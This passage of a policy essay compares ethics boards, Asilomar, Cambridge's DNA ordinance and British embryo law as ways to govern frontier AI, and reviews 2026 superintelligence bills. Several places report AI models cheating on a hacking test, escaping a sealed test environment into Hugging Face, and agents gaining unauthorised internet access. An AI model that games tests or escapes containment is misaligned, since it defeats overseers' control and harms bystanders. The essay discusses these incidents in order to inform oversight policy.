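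No public conflict has tested the trust. The nearest precedent is at OpenAI, whose directors had no duty to maximise profits and used their power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and employees who held shares in the company pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he was back five days later and that two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. She seems right to be cautious, since Anthropic's trustees and directors also depend on employees who could leave for a competitor, and their legal authority is much less useful if using it would make most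 of the staff quit.

OpenAI has since given its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until a model meets safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report from Tweakers. That power applies too late in a model's life to have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which involved models, including an unreleased one, that were cheating on a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's 2026 rules also require a review before its own staff can use a model, and developers must make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for the next stage.

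This is the closest any company has come to an IRB for models, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the reviews have some force. But OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review these decisions, and there is no public example of the board committee overruling the leadership. The reviews apply when a model moves from one stage to the next, so they don't settle whether OpenAI should begin training a stronger one. California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches trial, the court may learn more about how these internal reviews work than OpenAI has disclosed.

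### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Nobody could list everyone a frontier model might harm, whereas the board reviewing the arthritis trial could have listed all 200 people it was protecting. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer and had not agreed to take part in a test before the break-in. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the break-in to a new aircraft on a test flight crashing onto people who were not passengers.

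Medical research can hurt bystanders too, since a volunteer infected in a vaccine trial could pass the infection on. Researchers can isolate such volunteers until the danger has passed. OpenAI's sealed test environment was supposed to contain the models in the same way, but they got out.

Individual consent is an even bigger difference. A medical board can approve a trial with serious risks partly because each patient can refuse to join. People who decline to use a chatbot still face the risk that somebody else will use one to make a weapon, so an AI board would have to accept that risk for them. In the 2024 survey on thresholds, experts strongly rejected letting companies set the limits alone, and a board appointed by the company has only a slightly better claim to set them.

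General-purpose systems are also hard to assess. A trial protocol describes one drug, one dose and one kind of patient. After reviewing its proposals, Stanford HAI concluded that it was more productive to examine a technology in the setting where people would use it. A panel can do that for a maths tutor or a cancer test, but a hospital, a law firm and a fraudster may all be using the same frontier model at the same time. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, a board could approve some uses and require the developer to block others. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it permits every use at once, and the board can't withdraw its approval as it can stop a trial.

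Frequent updates would strain even an efficient board. A full review at Mount Sinai typically takes more than two months, and OpenAI has had a new model ready within a month of the last one. Reviewing every change would be impractical, but skipping the small ones would be risky because a little extra training can alter a model's behaviour. The FDA can partly solve this problem for medical software by approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the original product. This works when the manufacturer can predict what each change will do, but AI developers often can't predict what a larger training run will produce.

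Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. IRBs already read drug companies' confidential plans. Jordan points out that public clinical trial registries have protected commercial information, and she proposes a similar registry for AI projects. But a board needs to know what to ask for. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that researchers and IRB members may not know the right questions to ask to get inside a vendor's "black box".

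Secrecy is a bigger problem when the board wants to explain its decisions to the public. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, one of its new outside evaluators, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and argues that the arrangement as a whole gives less access than Altman had promised. An ethics board with similar terms could make a well-informed decision and still be unable to show outsiders why they should accept it.

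### Patients and users

The medical model fits AI well when researchers test a system on identifiable people. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system reads X-rays well enough to guide treatment. The patients are known, the system has one purpose, and doctors can stop using it if it performs badly.

Some medical centres have already adapted their reviews to such projects. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a three-stage process in which oversight increases as the system gains influence over patients' care. In the first stage, researchers develop the system on old, anonymised patient records, and its results must not affect anyone's treatment. The board checks that the records are anonymous and secure, and that the researchers have a plan for unexpected findings, such as a tumour in a training image. Moving to a later stage requires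 a new application or a change to the approved study. OpenAI's stages follow a similar logic, but hospital reviewers protect particular patients and can require their consent.

An ethics board is also suited to reviewing experiments on a product's users, though companies often run them without one. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed nearly 690,000 people either fewer positive posts or fewer negative ones, and found that this very slightly changed what they wrote. It had not asked them for specific consent. Cornell University's IRB decided that it didn't have to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and a Cornell researcher had seen only the results. A company could run a similar experiment on a chatbot's users to test whether flattery keeps lonely people talking for longer. A board could ask whether the users know about the experiment, whether it excludes children, and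 when the company must stop it.

Such a board would still need the authority to make binding decisions. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the AI accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum. They dropped their plans to publish only after the moderators exposed the experiment and users protested.

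## How have other fields combined expert review with public decision?

In two earlier disputes over biology, outside advice became law, unlike the Zurich committee's advice. One was over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. It ended with a city council setting the conditions under which Harvard could do the work. The other was over human embryos in Britain, where Parliament decides what researchers and doctors may do and a regulator decides which clinics and patients may go ahead. Verity Harding, who used to run public policy at DeepMind, thinks the British system is a good model for AI.

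### The scientists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of the inquiry.

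Berg and six other scientists met for a day in April 1974. In July their group asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The request was much like a decision about how capable AI should become. The group had no power to enforce it, but as far as anyone knows, other researchers complied.

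The group also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg drew up the final list of about 150 guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Four lawyers came too, and sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

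For three days the scientists argued about how likely a modified organism was to escape, survive and do harm. On the last night the organisers wrote a statement that matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Most work could resume with safeguards, but the most dangerous experiments should wait. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions. The next day a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Jordan later took this committee as a model for AI.

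The NIH published its own guidelines in June 1976. They ranked physical containment from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory. They also required biological containment, the use of weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists had decided whether the research should resume, and a committee of mostly scientists had drafted the terms. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, so a privately funded drug company could legally ignore them.

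### What Asilomar left out

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, pointed out that the Asilomar meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends". The organisers also ruled out any discussion of biological weapons. They said a 1972 treaty already covered these, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). That reason looks poor in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent five scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

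The scientists must have known about the wider questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how widely people were already discussing human genetic engineering in the early 1970s. At Asilomar, a left-wing group called Science for the People distributed an open letter demanding public participation and a longer pause, but Fredrickson notes that the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

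One of the four non-scientists at Asilomar brought many of its leaders back 25 years later. They agreed that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers deliberately narrowed the questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The narrow agenda is defensible up to a point, because molecular biologists knew a lot about whether *E. coli* could spread a gene but had no special claim to decide whether anyone should alter human beings. They would probably also have failed to agree about that in three and a half days. However, no other body was working on the questions the organisers left out.

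### Eight residents examine the evidence

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists thought this was dangerous. A local newspaper ran the story on its cover in June 1976, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In the recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he asks the scientists to avoid abbreviations, or "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople.

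On July 7 the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether P3 research could harm public health.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. In a letter to the council published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had considered a panel of scientists but doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He picked ordinary residents instead. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest,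 which left four men and four women as voting members. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University who was sympathetic to Science for the People. Another was an infectious disease doctor, but none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

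The board could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. It met for about four months, heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from senior NIH officials to laboratory technicians. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof beyond all reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city.

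Members could see where the experts' arguments were weak without mastering molecular biology. In comments published in Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, Krimsky wrote that many assurances of safety rested on analogies, evolutionary theory or a small amount of data. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. Park and Thacher think it helped a great deal that the board could hear local scientists who disagreed with Harvard and MIT. A board that heard only from the universities might not have known what to ask.

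The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research, with conditions stricter than the NIH's. The mayor's proposal for a complete ban failed. On February 7, 1977, the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria, and the city prohibited experiments that needed stronger containment than P3. Many of the other conditions dealt with human error. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, check that their bacteria were the right strain, and try to detect whether any were living in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed a technician and a community representative. A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories, and violators faced a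 fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

The residents on the board judged whether the precautions were good enough, and elected councillors decided whether to adopt their advice. Specialists on the institutional committees still examined individual experiments, and the city committee checked their work. But the board considered the wider ethics of genetic research beyond its remit, so Cambridge left those questions unaddressed, as Asilomar had.

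Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the board was praised by both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it. Meselson's one reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria was strict enough for P4 work. The board's chairman replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city had banned work the NIH allowed. Some Harvard scientists had to borrow space in other laboratories.

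No public health disaster has followed, in Cambridge or anywhere else. This doesn't prove that the rules prevented one, because experiments under looser rules elsewhere caused none either.

More surprisingly, the rules didn't drive the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge. When the company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge partly because the political fight there was over, while nearby towns were still unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville after about 200 residents came to question its plans. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to an annual review in which it might lose its permit after spending millions. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of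 them under almost any rules.

### Fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create embryos in a dish, and researchers wanted to study those that patients didn't use. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of 16 people to recommend a policy. Mary Warnock, a philosopher, chaired the committee, and its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and one embryologist, Anne McLaren.

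The committee reported in 1984. Most members wanted to allow research on an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation and make it a crime to go further. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, which is the first sign of a body with a head end and a tail end. Until then the embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as one particular person. McLaren could explain this to the others, but the biology didn't settle how much an embryo matters morally. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more objected to creating embryos for research. Warnock later defended using a number of days as the limit by saying that everyone can count to 14.

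Parliament took another six years to legislate. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended embryo research, but it ran out of time before becoming law. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned to change MPs' minds. In 1990 MPs, free to vote according to conscience, supported research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act wrote the 14-day limit on embryo research into law, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses clinics and research projects. The authority's chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of the other members can be either.

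### Mitochondrial donation

Parliament faced a harder question when researchers in Newcastle set out to prevent mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal illness. In pronuclear transfer, one of two techniques for avoiding this, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. A daughter could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the decision affects people who can't consent. The technique also destroys an embryo.

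The HFEA licensed the Newcastle team's research in 2005, when using the results to treat patients was still illegal. In 2008, according to *Rendered invisible*, Parliament amended the act so that later regulations could permit treatment. Treatment remained illegal, but Parliament had settled how it would decide whether to allow it if the research succeeded.

The HFEA then collected evidence on the scientific and ethical questions separately. A panel of scientists reviewed the safety research in 2011, 2013 and 2014. For the ethical questions, the authority ran workshops, a survey, open meetings and a questionnaire in 2012. It found broad support and sent its advice to the government in March 2013. Most people who answered the health department's later consultation on the draft regulations were opposed, but they had chosen to reply, while the survey used a representative sample.

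In February 2015, the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords approved them by 280 to 48. On October 29 that year, Britain became the first country to permit licensed treatment, according to *Mitochondrial Replacement*.

The vote allowed doctors to use the technique in principle, but no clinic could start yet. The scientific panel carried out a fourth review, and in December 2016 the HFEA decided that the evidence was good enough for cautious use. It licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. Since then, an HFEA committee has considered each patient separately. To approve treatment, it must find that her eggs carry a particular risk of faulty mitochondria and that a child who inherited them would face a significant risk of serious disease. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, each of whom could still decline treatment.

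*Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, published in July 2025, reports the first results. The clinic offered women with lower levels of faulty mitochondria a less drastic alternative, testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Of the 22 women who tried pronuclear transfer, eight became pregnant. Eight babies had been born and one pregnancy was continuing. Faulty DNA made up 0 to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA detected in the babies' blood, and serious disease usually appears only at much higher levels. These are good results, but eight young children are too few to rule out problems later in life.

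The separation between public and expert questions was never perfect. MPs argued about safety as well as ethics, and the HFEA's lay members helped decide when the evidence was strong enough, which is partly a value judgement. But treatment required both Parliament's permission and the HFEA's approval on safety, so either body could block it.

### Harding's case for copying Warnock

Harding's book *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press) is about what AI policy can learn from the space race, IVF and the internet. She rejects the popular comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone," she told TIME. She admires the Warnock committee because a philosopher led a mixed group to a clear limit that the public could accept and researchers could work with. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, interviewed her and credits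 the resulting regulation of IVF with taking the politics out of the technology.

That was true only in the long run, since MPs first came close to ending the research. But the history supports Harding's main point. People who disagreed about what an embryo is could live with the same law for decades, and scientists didn't have to win the moral argument before they could work. The objection to her model is that Britain had several advantages that AI regulators may lack.

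One was the small number of laboratories. Only one clinic in Britain is licensed to carry out mitochondrial donation, and inspectors can visit it. Frontier AI is fairly similar in this respect, since it has only a handful of developers. The similarity ends if one of them publishes a model for anyone to download. Mitochondrial donation can't spread that way because it requires trained embryologists and a sterile laboratory.

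Embryo research also moved slowly. Scientists first transferred nuclei between fertilised mouse embryos in the early 1980s, according to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*. Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, count 17 years of debate before Britain allowed mitochondrial donation. Warnock's committee began work eight years before its limit became law, so a similar committee on AI that started now might lead to a law in 2034. Cambridge moved much faster, passing its ordinance less than eight months after the first hearing. But the council stopped the disputed experiments while it deliberated, and no government has done that for frontier AI training.

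The slow pace also meant that the 14-day limit stopped hardly any research for more than 30 years, because until 2016 nobody had managed to grow a human embryo in a dish for close to two weeks. Once scientists could reach the limit, they began asking for more time, and in 2024 the HFEA itself proposed 28 days. An AI limit strict enough to matter would probably face such pressure within months, from companies with far more money at stake. According to the South Seattle Emerald article, even Asilomar probably could not be repeated today, because biologists now have so much to gain financially. Biogen's example is more hopeful, since the company had plenty of money at stake and still preferred strict rules to unpredictable ones. However, all the towns it was choosing among might have imposed rules, while an AI company can hope to avoid rules altogether.

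National control was good enough for embryos even though people could avoid it by going abroad. In 2016 an American team announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation in Mexico, where no law prevented it. If the treatment had gone wrong, it would have harmed him and his family but nobody in Britain, whereas a dangerous AI model trained abroad could hurt people in Britain whatever Parliament had decided. Cambridge councillors were aware of the same problem on a smaller scale. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Barbara Ackermann, who guided the recommendations through the council, said that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

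An identifiable procedure is the hardest advantage to reproduce for AI. Pronuclear transfer is a known series of steps for a known group of diseases, so Parliament could permit it and continue to forbid other changes to inherited DNA. An inspector can also check an embryo's age. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which the EU already counts. Unlike a 14-day limit for embryos, a computing limit would become outdated as better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit or let a regulator do it.

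Harding's model therefore fits some deployment decisions better than decisions about capability. For example, Parliament could decide whether companies may offer AI companions to children, and a regulator could then examine each product. For capability, the most useful part to copy may be the 2008 amendment, which let Parliament settle the procedure seven years before it had to vote on the treatment. A legislature could similarly ban the training of models that carry out AI research without human help until it has approved regulations and a regulator has licensed the developer. But it would have to define such models before anyone had built one, whereas the Newcastle team had already been working on embryos for three years by 2008.

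## Who has the last word when the public and the experts conflict?

Britain's law on mitochondrial donation let either Parliament or the embryo regulator block the treatment. With AI, the public and the experts may disagree more openly. Most specialists might consider a new model safe while most voters oppose building it, or voters might want a product that specialists think is dangerous. A government should decide in advance whose view prevails, because otherwise the losing side can dispute the procedure as well as the result.

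### Five ways to settle a conflict

Letting experts decide is the simplest rule, and they are more likely than most people to notice a flaw in a safety test, but expertise doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives the example of social media platforms, which gave people far more ways to publish and find information. The public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri defines legitimacy as people's belief that someone holds power rightfully. He thinks they are more likely to believe this when an institution they already recognise makes the rules, when they can follow the reasons, and when they can get an impartial review. An expert panel could publish clear reasons and hear appeals, but an elected body would still have to authorise it.

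Letting the public decide, normally by referendum, provides that authority. But a majority could approve a model that nearly every specialist thought might help someone start a pandemic, and many of the victims would be people in other countries who had no vote.

Giving the public and the experts each a veto protects against both mistakes, but its effect depends on what the law allows by default. When the two disagree, a project stops if the law requires both to approve it, but goes ahead if the law allows it until both object. The United States is closer to the second arrangement. Companies may train what they like unless Congress passes a law and the president signs it, or two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. A limit that voters and specialists both want could therefore still fail to become law.

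Another option is for one side to set limits and the other to act within them. In British embryo research, for example, Parliament limits how many days an embryo can be grown, and a regulator licenses the projects. The roles could also be reversed, so that experts identify the models too dangerous for anyone to release, and voters or their representatives choose what to do with the rest. Either way, somebody has to revise the limits when a model turns out to have an unforeseen ability.

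Finally, an elected legislature can hear both sides and decide for itself. It can write a compromise, which a referendum can't, and voters can remove its members afterwards. But it can also overrule both the public and the experts, and companies can lobby it.

### A ban that both sides would have to lift

The best-known proposal to give both sides a veto is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus "that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

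| | Strong public support | No strong public support |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad scientific consensus on safety** | Ban may end | Ban stays |
| **No such consensus** | Ban stays | Ban stays |

Three of the four combinations leave the ban in place, and the fourth permits a government to lift it but doesn't require it to. According to Hardin, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that this was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is partly right, but a company could satisfy every scientist and still have to wait for public support.

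Some invented figures illustrate how much caution a double veto adds. Suppose experts would wrongly approve a dangerous project 10% of the time and the public 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both approve it only 4% of the time. Now suppose experts would approve a safe project 80% of the time and the public 60%. Both approve it 48% of the time, so the rule blocks 52% of safe projects. If voters simply follow the experts, the dangerous project gets through 10% of the time, as it would if the experts decided alone.

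The Statement names nobody to certify that its conditions have been met. The UN's panel of 40 experts is an obvious candidate to judge the scientific condition, but it reviews published research and is not allowed to recommend policies. Whoever judged that condition would have to decide how much agreement is broad and which scientists count, and safety researchers and other AI academics give very different answers about catastrophic risk. The wording also requires scientists to predict how developers will behave. They might agree that a method of controlling superintelligence works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it properly.

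Public buy-in is also hard to measure, because a poll's result depends on its wording and a referendum covers only one country. If "strong" buy-in meant three-quarters of the public, scientific evidence alone would not be enough, because 30% of Americans in the poll that Transformer reported would never accept superhuman AI. A legislature that adopted the Statement would need to specify in law who certifies scientific agreement and public buy-in, and what majority each requires. Otherwise, whoever chose the scientists and wrote the poll would have the last word.

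The case for waiting is that extinction would be permanent, while a government could later lift a ban. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that humanity will not get a second chance to avoid engineering its own extinction. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models so that society can adapt to the ones it has and broadly debate the next step. Supporters of the Statement add that controllable tools for particular problems could deliver many of the benefits in the meantime.

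Opponents reply that waiting would also lead to deaths, since superintelligent systems might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people for decades. They also worry that China will build such a system first. Weaker AI can already do a great deal, so the medical loss from waiting depends on how much superintelligence would add. But the most capable AI systems today are general-purpose models, so their successes don't show that tools built for particular problems would be enough.

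A small group of sceptical scientists could also keep the ban in place indefinitely by refusing to join a consensus. That is a serious defect if the danger turns out to be small. Still, for a decision that could kill everyone, it seems better to risk waiting too long than going ahead too early, provided other countries wait as well. The same rule would work poorly for most deployment decisions. A hospital that makes a mistake with a scheduling program can switch it off, and patients would gain nothing from a national vote on it.

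### What three bills would let officials do

Legislators in Britain and the United States are considering several laws on frontier AI. Three proposals from autumn 2026 would give the last word to very different people.

| | What the legislature would settle | Who would decide particular cases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill (UK) | Nobody may develop superintelligence | The Home Secretary; courts try offences | Introduced; no government support |
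| Sanders and Casar's bill (US) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until there are rules | A new federal department, with expert advisers | Introduced in both houses; not passed |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | Which risks are serious enough to block a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A discussion draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

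Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented his bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on September 8. ControlAI's published text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that could seriously damage national security by subverting or sidelining the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could face life in prison, as could anyone who deliberately worked on AI that does AI research largely by itself.

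Parliament would make those choices, but the Home Secretary would make most of the later ones. The minister would prescribe the precautions that developers must take to keep their systems from improving at cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, acquiring money or designing weapons. The minister would first have to give Parliament an assessment of the threats and how each precaution reduces them, and the rules would take effect unless Parliament objected. The minister would have to consider the best scientific evidence, but no expert panel could veto the rules and there would be no public vote. The text has no procedure for ending the ban if scientists became confident, so a later Parliament would have to change the law.

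Few private members' bills, which backbenchers introduce without the government, pass. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that they run short of parliamentary time. On the day Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

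Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* later that month. Under the bill, Congress itself would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. According to the sponsors' summary, a board of AI experts would give the department independent advice. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

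Much would depend on how the department interpreted the definition. The summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while the sponsors' later announcement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to systems that exceed it across most domains. An official could plausibly find that today's best models already meet the summary's broader definition. Unlike the Statement, the bill would not let agreement among scientists and the public end the ban, although Congress could still repeal it.

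Anthropic's draft, which Politico revealed on October 16, would make it much harder to stop a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

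Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would give the department's opinion no special weight. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin thinks these rules could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. In June, Amodei had argued that the government needed more power to block dangerous models than existing law provides.

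Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft reasonable but too weak, accepts that someone who distrusts the executive might want to limit its emergency powers. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised clearer wording on which state laws the bill would override.

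The main alternative in the House is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order without asking a judge. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of the bill's two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it, and the other, a Republican, hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

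*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Overriding a Trump veto of a ban would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would be up to 11 senators short. Trump told the UN in September that he would "only encourage superintelligence", though he seemed to mean AI in general. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should include.

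### Months, weeks and hours

Whoever makes the final decision also has to make it in time. Oldham's California initiatives were ready for signature gathering in February 2026 and would have gone to voters nine months later, in November. The French climate convention took about as long. OpenAI had a new model ready within a month of the previous one. An assembly that began by examining the latest model could finish after several newer ones had replaced it.

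Legislatures aren't much faster. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly calls fast for Congress. More than four months later it still hadn't passed.

If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and starts copying itself, there may be only hours to respond, which is too little time to poll the public or wait for specialists to reach a consensus. A minister, a regulator or the company's own staff will have to act. The public can still have a say if the legislature decides beforehand who may order a halt, on what evidence and for how long.

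Governments that lack such powers tend to improvise. On June 12, 2026, American export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, forced Anthropic to stop access to two models. It restored access on July 1, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The episode shows that officials can halt a model without a new AI law. But Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that improvising this way damaged relations with American allies. He would let the government halt a model first and the company then challenge the decision quickly in court.

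Sobel's bill would similarly let a Home Secretary who reasonably believed that a model's dangerous abilities posed a material risk to national security order its developer to stop an activity, even if the developer had broken no rule. The order could last up to six months. To renew it, the minister would have to review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. The bill would also require the government to write plans for such an emergency and rehearse them every six months.

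Six months is a long time for a company to lose a product on one minister's judgement. A better compromise between Anthropic's draft and Sobel's bill would let an official order an immediate halt that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it. The judge could extend the halt if the danger was plausible, without requiring proof that a catastrophe was imminent. This would limit political abuse while still letting the government stop a model before a hearing.

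Officials can use emergency powers only if they know there is an emergency. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had gained access to the internet, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The Hugging Face break-in would not have reached Anthropic's proposed threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A law should therefore require companies to monitor their systems and report incidents much smaller than those that justify a halt.

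### Models built abroad

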